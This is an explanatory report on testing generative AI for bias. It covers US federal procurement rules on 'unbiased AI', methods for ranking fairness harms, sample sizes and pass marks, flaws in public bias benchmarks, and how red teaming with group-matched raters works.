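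The four views conflict less if a developer follows the explicit request first, then the time and place it implies, and uses a general default only for what remains. Raghavan's explanation comes close to this approach, which would have prevented the images of Black Nazis and still let the theatre company have its poster. The approach doesn't settle how to depict an unspecified person in the present day, and there the disagreement is about values. People who think pictures should describe the world will see an even mix of surgeons as a distortion, while those who think pictures also shape the world will see 90 men out of 100 as the distortion. Urman and colleagues decline to define good cultural representation and argue that the people depicted should have a say in it.

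### The US government's order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order names no company, but the Founding Fathers and Vikings closely resemble the Gemini pictures. The order attributes this to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy, and its definition of that ideology includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Google's account of the Gemini pictures is less political, since Raghavan described a reasonable aim that lacked exceptions.

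The order restricts which language models agencies can buy, not what companies sell to the public. Agencies must buy only models developed according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the second principle partly through disclosure, for example by showing the agency its system prompt. A vendor that breaks the contract and doesn't fix the breach may have to pay for removing the model.

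The White House budget office turned this into purchasing rules on December 11, 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures. Vendors must supply at least a usage policy, a summary of the model and its tests, guidance for users and a way to report biased output. An agency may also ask about hidden instructions, filters and the results of bias tests. The memo expires after two years unless the office decides otherwise.

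Agencies, including the Department of Energy (2026), have since been writing the principles into their own rules. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported on October 1, 2026 that the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying, had issued a standard AI contract clause ahead of formal rulemaking. The clause was due to take effect on October 19, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

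Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of a draft of that clause, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version incorporated some of the public comments, but people who welcomed it still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Others liked the budget office's approach from the start. Arrieta, a former federal technology official, said the memo "is not about banning models at all" but about accountability in contracts, and warned that agencies could still implement it badly (Federal News Network, 2025, *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools*).

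Another objection, one of principle, is that the neutrality rule covers judgements that developers build in intentionally, not skews that a model picks up from its data. An image generator that drew nearly all pilots as men because of its training pictures would seem to comply, while one with a hidden instruction to draw more female pilots might not. Anyone who thinks the first result is unfair will see the rule as protecting it. The order's defenders can answer that a secret instruction takes a decision away from the user, and that the rule allows for an instruction the user can see. On this narrower point, they largely agree with Urman and colleagues that people should be able to find out what a product does to their prompts.

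The order may change little for image generators, which produced its best-known example but face its weakest requirements. It defines a language model as one that generates text, and the budget office asks agencies buying image generators to use its guidance only "where practicable".

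## Which fairness problems should a company test first?

A company usually has to decide which bias tests to run, because it can't run them all. Suppose its product has eight uses and works in ten languages, and the company wants to check six characteristics, such as age and religion, with five groups in each. That makes 30 groups and 2,400 combinations of group, language and use. Some failures affect only people who belong to two of the groups, such as Black women, and including every such pair raises the total to 32,400. If one tester generated 100 outputs for each combination and spent 30 seconds reading each output, the reading would take 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work, and the company would replace the model many times before the tester finished.

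Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, write that researchers and evaluators often have to choose which fairness concerns to measure, and that they currently do so ad hoc. They warn that this ad hoc approach can waste resources and create a false sense of security that hides serious harms.

### A procedure in seven steps

Take an invented company whose app writes children's stories and drafts résumés. It could choose its tests like this:

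1. Describe the product and its users: what people ask for, in which languages, and what happens to the output afterwards. A story goes to a child, while a résumé goes to an employer who never sees the app.
2. List the people whom the product could harm, and how. Some of them may never use it, such as the members of a religion that a story mocks.
3. Collect known failures from published audits, news reports and users' complaints.
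4. Run a small pilot on ordinary requests to get a rough failure rate for each harm on the list.
5. Rank the harms.
6. Give each harm near the top an owner, who runs the test, and decide who can delay a release if the result is bad.
7. Go through the list again after each change to the model, the system prompt, the languages or the customers.

Complaints are a poor guide on their own. Raman and colleagues point out that incident reports depend on users recognising a harm, and that people may not immediately realise when a pervasive harm has affected them. A parent may well complain about a story that mocks their religion, but probably not about a tenth bear character being male. A list of problems based only on complaints would therefore contain many inappropriate portrayals and few omissions.

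The pilot is better at finding omissions, because they are often common, but it can easily miss rare failures. If one story in 1,000 demeans somebody, a pilot of 100 stories will contain no example about nine times out of ten. A serious harm should stay on the list even if the pilot doesn't find it.

For the sixth step, Google describes how it divides the work in its ProFair (proactive algorithmic product fairness) testing. A program manager organises the projects and records what the teams learn. Analysts design tests, run them before launch and train product teams to test their own work. In a small company, one person might do all of this, but will have little influence unless somebody senior is willing to hold back a launch.

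### What to write down for each harm

"Bias against women" is too vague to rank. Truong and colleagues suggest breaking unfairness into three parts: the harm or benefit at stake, the "morally arbitrary" factors that shouldn't affect who gets it, and the "morally decisive" factors that can justify a difference. Their condition for fairness, which comes from political philosophy, is:

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

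Here b is the harm or benefit, s and s′ are two groups that differ only in arbitrary factors, d is the level of the decisive factors, and F is the distribution of b. This means that people with the same level of the decisive factors should have the same chance of each outcome, whichever group they belong to.

For the résumé feature, b could be the share of a user's past jobs that the draft includes, s the user's gender, and d the career the user typed in. If drafts for men with 25 years of experience include 95% of their jobs on average, and drafts for women with the same careers include 80%, the condition fails. The condition still allows a longer résumé for somebody with 25 years of experience than for somebody with five.

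The condition fits résumés better than stories. A fictional bear isn't wronged by being written as male, so the harm falls on readers, who each lose very little from any one story. The decisive factor is also a feature of the request, such as a monastery setting, rather than of a person. The company can still fill in the three parts for its stories, but people will disagree more about the answers.

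### Google's guide as a documented example

In Google's product fairness guide, Rashid and colleagues use WikiDialog, a Google dataset of 11 million computer-generated conversations about Wikipedia topics, as a case study. One person working full time would need about 46 years to read every conversation at 30 seconds each, so the guide uses a four-step framework: understand the dataset, identify potential unfair bias, define which data to examine, then evaluate and mitigate.

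The first step is to find out who will use the data and for what. Developers would use the WikiDialog dataset to train conversational search systems, which the public might then use. The second step is to describe a failure to look for under each of six characteristics (age, class, gender, race and ethnicity, religion, and sexual orientation). For religion, the failure is a question that describes non-Christians negatively in terms of competence, social position or violence.

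To find examples, a program searches a sample of 1,115 conversations for sensitive words. Single words are of little use, so the program then looks for combinations, such as a word for a group together with a negative adjective. A person reads the first eight matches and decides whether they are unfair. Several of the generated questions linked Islam with violence, and race kept coming up in one conversation though it seemed irrelevant to the subject.

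Rashid and colleagues admit that their list of characteristics centres on the United States and that they may have missed problems in other countries and languages. Caste, for example, isn't one of the six, though a company with many customers in India would probably want to test for it early. Their word list also leaves out various regions and nationalities. The program that sorted words by tone counted "submissive" as positive, so a search for negative words could miss a question about submissive women.

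A word search also can't find a missing group, because a missing group produces no matches. The guide's table lists failures without ranking them, so a company that has filled in a similar table still has to rank its entries.

### Five criteria for ranking

These are the five criteria, with invented answers for women whose résumés the app undersells:

| Criterion | Question | Answer for the résumés |
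|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly does one failure affect a person? | She may lose an interview |
| Number of people affected | How many people does the failure reach each month? | About 2,000 |
| Likelihood | In what share of the relevant outputs does it happen? | One in ten |
| Reversibility | Can the person or the company undo the damage? | Easily before she sends the résumé, hardly at all afterwards |
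| Legal duty | Does a law ban the failure, require a test for it or make the company liable? | It depends on who uses the tool |

The figure of 2,000 people affected already includes the likelihood, because it is one in ten of the 20,000 older women who use the feature. Multiplying it by one in ten again would count the likelihood twice.

Under Principle 24 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), any company that can't address all its harms to human rights at once should start with the most severe ones and those that a delay would make impossible to remedy. Severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether they can be restored to their earlier position. Three of the five criteria are therefore part of the UN's definition of severity, while likelihood has a smaller role.

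NIST's generative AI profile (2024) lists harmful bias among 12 risks. It builds on the agency's general AI risk framework, which defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, so a mild failure carries more weight if it happens constantly. The profile's suggested ways to estimate likelihood include field tests with people from particular groups and prompts with very little context, such as "leader" or "bad guys". Both documents are voluntary. In July 2025 the White House recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, so a company should check for a newer version.

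### A worked example

Suppose the invented company's pilot suggests three problems. Half of its stories have no female character. One in ten résumés for older women leaves out or plays down their experience, much as ChatGPT gave women less experience than men. And one story in 1,000 demeans a group of people. The company rates severity from 1, for something that hardly affects a person on a single occasion, to 4, for humiliation or a lost opportunity. It then calculates a score for each problem:

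score = monthly outputs × failure rate × severity

| Problem | Monthly outputs | Failure rate | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No female character in a story | 400,000 | 0.50 | 1 | 200,000 |
| Older women's résumés undersold | 20,000 | 0.10 | 4 | 8,000 |
| Demeaning depiction in a story | 400,000 | 0.001 | 4 | 1,600 |

By this score, the missing female characters come first by a wide margin. The failure rate of 0.50 is too high, because even a fair collection would include some stories without a female character. If 30% of comparable stories by human writers had none, the failure rate would drop to 0.20 and the score to 80,000, which is still ten times the score for the résumés.

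A severity-first rule ranks the problems by severity and uses the number of failures only to break ties. This moves the missing characters from first place to last. The résumés and the demeaning stories tie at 4, and breaking the tie by number puts the résumés first, with 2,000 failures a month against 400. The company could instead break the tie by whether the person can still correct the problem. The demeaning stories would then come first, because a woman can edit a draft résumé before she sends it, but a child has already read the story. This second tie-break reverses the order given by the scores.

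The severity scale is part of the reason the two methods disagree so strongly. Multiplying by 4 treats an undersold résumé as exactly four times as bad as a story without a female character, which nobody at the company has reason to believe. The résumés would need a severity of 100 to equal the missing characters, and the demeaning stories would need 500. The company can ask its staff whether they would rather prevent one undersold résumé or 100 stories without a female character.

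If the four levels were worth 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points instead, the scores would be 2,000,000 for the résumés, 400,000 for the demeaning stories and 200,000 for the missing characters. The order would be the same as ranking by severity first and breaking ties by numbers. A company that uses scores should try at least two scales and distrust any ranking that changes between them.

### Which rule suits which product

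Scores work well when the possible harms are about equally serious. A company that sells stock illustrations, and has already dealt with sexual and demeaning images, may still have problems such as showing too few women as engineers and too few older people in offices. It makes sense to start with whichever problem affects the most images.

Testing the most severe problems first is the better rule for products that affect jobs, loans, health care or school discipline. A school should test early whether a model is more likely to recommend suspending Latasha than Erin, even if the school suspends few pupils. Scores that count how many people a problem affects also disadvantage small groups, and a ranking that always put those groups last would itself be unfair. Non-binary people are about 1.6% of the population by one estimate, so a failure that affects only them would have to be more than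 60 times as severe, or as frequent, to score as high as one that affects everybody.

Testing the most severe problems first also has a weakness, because a team can always imagine another terrible thing a model might do. The team could spend a year looking for failures that never happen while half the model's stories leave out girls. To prevent this, the company could put a problem in the top level only if somebody has seen it in a similar product or can describe step by step how it would occur in this one.

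For a product with several uses, such as the hypothetical app, it is probably best to combine the approaches by testing the most severe level first and using scores to order the rest. The company should also consider how long each test takes. A program can count the pronouns in a few hundred stories in an afternoon, so there is no reason to delay that test until the slower work of comparing résumés is finished.

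### What the maker and the deployer can each test

The invented company is a deployer because it builds its app on a model from another company, the maker. A company that substantially changes the model may count as both under EU law. The deployer and the maker have access to different information.

A maker can examine the training data and compare versions of the model from different stages of training. Raman and colleagues want makers to study which biases survive pre-training and fine-tuning, and whether people can break their safeguards. They also think a maker should correct flagrant problems, such as a dataset in which every picture of a group is offensive. But they don't expect a maker to make a general-purpose model fair for every use. For example, a model that refuses to produce racist language may be useless to researchers who search old property deeds for clauses that barred people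 of certain races from owning a home.

Deployers know who their users are, what they request and what happens to the output. The invented company can test résumés using its own system prompt and format, for its customers' occupations. The maker can't, because it may not know that the résumé feature exists. Raman and colleagues therefore ask makers to disclose which companies use their models and in which fields. Without this disclosure, each side can blame the other when something goes wrong, and outsiders can't tell whether the same model is rejecting the same person for a job, a flat and a college place.

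They sort evaluations by when they happen, who runs them and whether the inputs are natural or synthetic:

| Stage and inputs | Run by the company | Run by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, synthetic inputs | Benchmarks | Bug bounties |
| Before release, natural inputs | Tests on historical data | Compliance audits |
| After release, synthetic inputs | Simulations | Public red teaming |
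| After release, natural inputs | A/B tests | Incident reports |

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each fault they find, and an A/B test compares results from two versions of a product given to different users. Testing for missing female characters requires only the first row, since a tester can write typical story requests. Testing the résumés also requires real careers, because invented ones may be too tidy to reveal what the model leaves out. User reports are valuable for finding rare demeaning stories, because 400,000 stories a month will include cases that no pilot contains.

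Before release, a tester has to guess how people will use the product. Early users may also differ from later ones, so a group that joins in the second year can run into a failure nobody looked for in the first. Raman and colleagues conclude that testing has to continue after launch.

To compare groups of real users, a deployer has to know which users belong to each group. Collecting that information can put people at risk, so an immigrant without papers or a gay user in a hostile country may have good reason not to share it. Raman and colleagues recommend collecting as few characteristics as possible and keeping them separate from other data. A company can also start by testing with invented users who differ in one detail, such as a first name, and collect real characteristics only if those tests leave an important question unanswered.

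### Legal duties in December 2026

A legal duty can move a problem up the list regardless of its score, but several of the relevant laws have changed or been delayed this year.

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs for recruiters, credit scoring and the scoring of exams as examples. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed these requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the act's third annex, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already regulate. The requirements were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the standards by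 October 2026.

Since December 2, 2026, the same amendment has also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. A company that offers an image generator in the EU should test for this content first, even if its pilot found no examples.

The amendment also makes some bias tests easier. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that makers of high-risk systems may, in exceptional cases, process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The permission also covers makers and deployers of other AI systems.

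The Civil Rights Act, the main US federal law on bias in hiring, is much older than AI. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that the act covers AI that screens job applicants. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination. The relevant part of the act concerns disparate impact, which occurs when a practice looks neutral but excludes more people from one group and isn't necessary for the job. The Trump administration opposes liability for disparate impact.

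Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that the agency was close to withdrawing its disparate impact guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for comparing selection rates. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commissioners voted 2 to 1 to do so on December 8. TrustList is a little-known website, so a company should confirm the vote with the agency. Employers could still be liable for disparate impact without the guidelines, because that liability comes from the Civil Rights Act.

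Companies that make hiring software can face that risk too. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, which sells such software. The ruling didn't decide whether Workday discriminated.

Two states have new rules that start on January 1, 2027. Colorado has repealed its 2024 AI law, which never took effect, and replaced it with a narrower one on automated decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and public services. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) requires companies that make these systems to give the companies that use them documentation of the systems' intended uses, training data and known limitations. Companies that use a system must tell people so, explain its role after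 an unfavourable decision, and offer a human review. Until 2030, the state's attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action.

The attorney general has said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The October draft of the rules kept the January date.

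California's rules apply only to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and only when a system makes a decision without meaningful human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that such a business must let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. The rules make an exception for a tool that only assesses whether an applicant can do the job, if it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that wants to use the exception has a strong reason to test the tool first.

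The invented company's résumé feature probably falls outside most of these hiring rules, because applicants use it and employers make their decisions without it. If the company started selling employers a feature that ranks the same résumés, the rules would apply to much of what it does, and it should test that feature first. None of the laws described here requires a company to check, for example, how many characters in a story are female, so a company that tested only what the law requires would skip nearly every representational harm apart from sexual images.

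### How teams choose in practice

Interviews with people who build AI products suggest that few teams have worked this way. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed another 267. Some teams had discovered serious fairness problems only when customers complained or the press wrote about them. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. These practitioners had trouble deciding which groups to focus on and getting data about them. Business pressures also affected their work, because companies put customers ahead of marginalised groups and wanted to deploy products at scale. Both studies date from before most companies used generative models, so practice may have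 changed.

Each of these pressures favours certain problems. Gender bias is easier to test for than class bias because teams can count gendered names and pronouns, but class stereotypes were among the most frequent in *StereoTales*. A team with a week left before launch will pick an existing benchmark, even if it has little to do with the product. Publicity favours failures that a single screenshot can show. An image of a Black Nazi soldier can embarrass a company within hours, but a model could write weaker résumés for thousands of women for years without any news coverage.

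Still, publicity does lead to change. Raman and colleagues cite audits of predictive policing that caused a public outcry, after which authorities suspended the systems or substantially changed how they used them. They also say that disclosure guarantees nothing unless people can act on it. A company can consider press coverage when it ranks its problems, but a news story is better evidence that a failure exists than that it is the worst one.

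The people harmed by biased output seldom help choose which problems to test first. Truong and colleagues cite several studies in which practitioners struggled most with involving them meaningfully. The strongest practical reason to involve them is that outsiders misjudge severity, as the British raters in *StereoTales* may have done with stereotypes from other countries. A product team of mostly young men may see a résumé that undersells the applicant as a minor wording fault, while a 58-year-old woman who has been looking for work for a year will probably consider it more serious.

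This approach has difficulties. Members of a group disagree, and different groups may want different things from the same product. Truong and colleagues also mention research in which members of the public understood the same fairness measure differently depending on how it was explained. A panel of ten people can't speak for all older women, and a company may be tempted to choose people who are easy to please.

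In a modest version, affected people would rate the severity of each problem before seeing the team's ratings, and the company would pay them for it. The company would still decide what to test but would have to explain any large difference between the two sets of ratings. In the worked example, the team gave the missing female characters a severity of 1. If parents and teachers gave them a 4, because the same children read hundreds of these stories, the score would rise to 800,000. All three problems would then have the same severity, and if the number of people affected broke ties, the missing characters would come first under either rule.

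## How can a company tell whether a fairness test means anything?

Once the invented company has ranked its problems, it needs tests whose results it can trust. Truong and colleagues call a test valid if it measures what the tester means to measure, and reliable if it gives similar results under slightly different conditions. They would discard an invalid test however reliable it is. For example, a program that searched résumés for insults would give the same answer every time, but it would never detect that a woman's last three jobs were missing.

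### From a worry to something countable

"The app undersells older women" is too vague to check. The company can instead count something visible in the output, such as jobs that the user entered but the draft leaves out. Two people checking the same draft should then get the same count.

To find out whether a user's group changes the result, the company needs matched prompts, which differ only in the group. It could enter each career four times, for a woman and a man at age 35 and again at age 60. Suppose the drafts for 60-year-old women include 15 percentage points fewer of their jobs than the other three versions. Comparing all the women with all the men would show a gap of only 7.5 points. The company should also use several names for each group, because names like Susan and Liam suggest different ages as well as different genders.

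*Fairness Testing in GenAI*, a guide from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, describes a test of this kind on Appraiser, a product that helps teachers write testimonials for their students. The testers built their prompts from the product's own template, varied the fields that teachers fill in, and counted adjectives linked to stereotyped personality traits. A student's achievements also affect a testimonial, so the testers used regression to separate that effect from the effect of the student's group.

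Some public benchmarks use poorly matched prompts. If a stereotype appears in only one sentence, a tester can't tell whether the model is reacting to the stereotype or to the rest of the sentence. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2022) cites a sentence from the benchmark StereoSet that is about a woman's confidence but also mentions a "boys club". The paper's own test draws on the same 50 sentence templates for every job.

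Matched prompts can't show which groups a model leaves out when the user doesn't specify one, because each prompt names a group. To test for that, the company needs ordinary requests that name no group, such as one for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be a pilot. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on requests for stories like this, user profiles and exercises for English learners, and compared the results with three benchmark-style tests of gender and occupation. The model that looked least biased on the benchmark-style tests was the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than chance would predict. Results on the realistic tasks were also largely uncorrelated with each other. The study covers only seven models and one kind of bias, but it is a good reason to test the requests that customers actually make.

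### How many outputs to collect

Suppose 2% of the characters in the app's stories are female, and each story has one character. The chance that 50 stories contain no female character is:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

So 50 stories will contain no female characters about 36% of the time. A tester who sees none can conclude that the share is probably below 6%, which is a serious shortage, but can't conclude that the app never writes female characters.

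The figure of 6% comes from asking which rate would produce an empty sample only 5% of the time. For a rate p and n samples, that is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which works out at about 3 / n. The same rule applies to demeaning stories, and the last column shows how many could remain in the app's 400,000 stories a month:

| Samples without a single case | True rate is probably below | Cases a month that could remain |
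|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 24,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 4,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 400 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 40 |

The company could find no demeaning stories in a sample of 3,000 and still be producing 400 a month, the number it already suspected from its pilot.

The rule also assumes that the samples resemble what users ask for. If all 3,000 stories come from one prompt, the result applies only to that prompt. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) measured how much this matters. It had eight recent models respond to 200 stereotyped statements in hundreds of different wordings and settings, then checked how well a sample of 200 answers per model would reproduce the overall bias score. When all 200 answers came from a single prompt template, the score was off by an average of 10.6 percentage points. With the same number of answers drawn from random combinations of statement and template, the error was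 1.9 points. The overall score is an average across the study's own templates, not real users' requests, so a company should spread its samples over prompts like those its customers write.

### Shares and single failures

A single story about a male bear doesn't show under-representation, so the company has to count characters across many stories and compare the share who are female with its baseline. Suppose it requires at least 40% of the characters with a gender to be female. If 43% of 400 such characters are female, the 95% interval runs from 38% to 48%, so the true share could be above or below 40%. If 43% of 1,600 are female, the interval narrows to between 41% and 45%, and the app passes.

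A story that portrays a religious group as vermin is different, because it can hurt a child who reads only that story. One example is enough to fail the test, and the company needs more samples only to estimate how often it happens. This rule is strict, since an app that produced one such story in 10,000 would still fail a test of 3,000 stories about a quarter of the time. But the company shouldn't rerun the test until the app passes, because an app that produced such stories ten times as often would still pass about once in 20 tries.

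For the same reason, the company should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a team under pressure can pick the threshold, group or prompts that make the product look fair. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) calls this "d-hacking", short for discrimination hacking, and notes that people can do it unintentionally. Tests can also find bias that isn't there. If a company tests 30 groups separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. The company should therefore retest any group that fails, using new prompts, before concluding that the problem is real.

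The company's test plan might look like this, with invented pass marks:

| Problem | What the tester counts | Prompts | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older women's résumés undersold | Share of past jobs included in the draft | 400 careers, each entered four times | Older women's share at most 3 points below any other group's, including the margin of error |
| Too few female characters | Female share of characters with a gender | Ordinary requests, until 1,600 characters have a gender | At least 40%, including the margin of error |
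| Demeaning depictions | Stories that raters judge demeaning | 3,000 requests, some of which name a group | None |

The tester should enter these prompts in the app itself, not send them to the underlying model, because the app's system prompt, filters and settings can change the result.

### Passing a test and still discriminating

Zollo and colleagues ran four experiments in which common tests gave the wrong impression.

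The first imitates an employer whose hiring manager reads short summaries instead of full résumés. The researchers had GPT-4o write 250 nameless résumés for a social work job. They made four copies of each, identical except for a name and email address typical of white, Black, Asian or Hispanic applicants, and had five small models summarise them. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, a common measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference text. Every model's scores were nearly equal across the four groups, within 0.02, and Llama-2-7B had the highest average, so an employer might well have chosen it. But after reading Llama's summaries, another language model that played the hiring manager invited white applicants for interview about 5 percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic applicants. When it read Gemma-2-2B's summaries, the largest gap was under 2 points.

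ROUGE can miss differences between summaries, as one pair written by a third model shows. Diego Hernandez's summary scored higher than John Harris's, 0.42 against 0.33, but it was about a quarter shorter and left out the word "compassionate". Only Harris got an interview. Measures of length, tone and relevant keywords would have shown that Gemma was the fairer choice. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the hiring manager was simulated and 5 points is only about a dozen of 250 applicants. Most of the gap probably came from the summaries, since it shrank when Llama summarised the résumés without names and the researchers added the names afterwards.

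The second experiment concerns automated red teaming, in which one model writes hostile questions and testers count how often another model gives a toxic answer. Seven models each wrote 1,000 questions about women for four chatbots. The combined results suggest that Llama3-8B was the worst of the four, but a company that had used only Mistral-7B's questions would have ranked Llama3-8B the best.

In the third, the researchers placed hostile questions about gay people after up to five ordinary exchanges about school maths or health. Gemma-2-2B looked worse than the larger Gemma-2-9B when the hostile question came first, but the larger model was generally worse when it came mid-conversation. A test of single questions would therefore have favoured the wrong model for a tutoring app.

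The fourth involves a setting that users can change. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion 3 for pictures of white, Black, Asian and Latina women, and a classifier scored how sexual each picture was. At a guidance setting of 3, the scores were similar for all four groups. As the setting rose, the score for Latina women climbed rapidly and was far above the others from 7 upwards, while the other scores hardly changed. A developer who tested only the lowest setting would have missed this.

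These models are now old, so their ranking no longer matters much, but the checks are still useful. A company can trace its model's output to the decision it affects, use more than one source of hostile questions, test in the middle of a conversation, and try the settings that users can change.

### When the format changes the answer

How a tester presents the material can also change the amount of bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, May 2026) reports a test with 2,019 tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English. Three models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They rated the two versions separately in one condition and side by side in the other.

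The researchers measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is the average gap between the two versions' scores divided by the standard deviation of the gaps. If the standard version scores 0.5 points higher on average and the standard deviation is 1, d is 0.5, which counts as a medium effect. All three models rated African American English less favourably even when they saw one tweet at a time, and side-by-side rating generally widened the difference. For DeepSeek-V3, d rose by 52% on average, and the number of traits with an effect above 0.5 went from 8 to 11. Other versions of Llama didn't consistently show the increase, so it doesn't apply to all models.

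The format also affected the researchers' attempt to fix the bias. They trained a Llama model to give both versions the same scores. This reduced the difference for half the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the difference grew for eight of the 12 when it compared them side by side. A company that ranks job applicants against each other should therefore test its model on such comparisons, since testing one application at a time could miss much of the bias.

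Small changes in a question's wording can change the result of a fairness test. Gan and colleagues asked their eight models whether they agreed with each statement, using five wordings with the same meaning. In 17.1% of cases, a model changed its answer at least once. Some of these changes were random, because repeating an identical question three times changed 6.3% of answers, compared with 10.5% for three different wordings. But a model's bias score varied by 5 to 14 points depending on the wording.

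### Faults in public benchmarks

The same researchers converted their statements into the formats of four bias benchmarks. In nine of the 28 possible pairs of models, the model that looked less biased in one format looked more biased in another. A company that chooses a model by its rank on one benchmark is therefore choosing partly by format, though the benchmarks' original questions might give different results.

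A fairness score also depends on how the tester counts refusals. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who work for Enkrypt AI, a vendor in this field, tested seven models on seven kinds of task. When GPT-5.4-mini had to choose which group should get authority or resources, it refused 22.9% of the time and gave the stereotyped answer every time it did choose. Its score on this task is 100% if the tester leaves out refusals and 77% if they count. When it completed sentences, it refused only 1.6% of the time, and 57.4% of its answers were stereotyped. Kumar and colleagues conclude that models resist stereotypes on obvious tests and reproduce them on subtle ones, but GPT-5.4-mini gave stereotyped answers more often on the more obvious of these two tests. These figures therefore support only the narrower conclusion that the result depends on the task.

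Many benchmarks also have simpler faults. Truong and colleagues cite earlier research that found typos, missing words and comparisons between groups that don't correspond to each other. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, *Measuring what Matters* (2025). It reports that only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, meaning material that was easy to get. *Measuring what Matters* recommends studying a model's failures to check whether they come from the quality the benchmark is supposed to measure or from something else. For example, a wrong answer to a bias question doesn't show prejudice if the model gave it because it misread a long sentence.

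A total score can also hide the result that matters to a product. *GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025) tested 12 models for several kinds of gender bias and found that they did relatively well on decisions but badly on gender representation when they invented characters. The company with the story app should look at the result for characters. Public benchmarks are still useful for a first comparison of models, but they can't replace a test of the product.

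### What red teaming adds and misses

A fixed set of prompts finds only the problems its designers thought of. Red teamers can adapt to the model's answers, but they tend to repeat familiar attacks if they choose their own targets. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this at Google by giving each tester specific instructions. A program chose the rule that the tester should get the model to break, how hard to push, what kind of use to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which group to target. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a Google model this way.

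Two people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale and gave their reasons. When a conversation targeted a demographic group, the raters normally belonged to that group, while medical professionals and fact-checkers rated conversations in their own fields. If the two ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. For comparison, the researchers also had people outside the targeted group rate some of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes:

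| Rule | Raters from the group who saw a violation | Other raters who saw a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |

Only the difference for hate speech was statistically significant. (The paper gives the combined figure for outside raters as 30% in one place and 39% in another, but neither can be the average of 41% and 41%.) Members of a group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, which outsiders may not recognise as insulting. Matching the testers to the group did not significantly change how often their attacks succeeded, so a company that can match only some of the people involved should start with the raters.

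Red teaming also misses some problems. The share of attacks that succeed doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter a failure. Weidinger and colleagues compared their red teamers' conversations with ones that real users had flagged. The users complained mostly about advice, computer code and refusals, while the red teamers' most common topics were gender stereotypes and racial bias. The red teamers also worked only in English. And a tester who is trying to provoke one offensive answer won't notice that female characters are missing.

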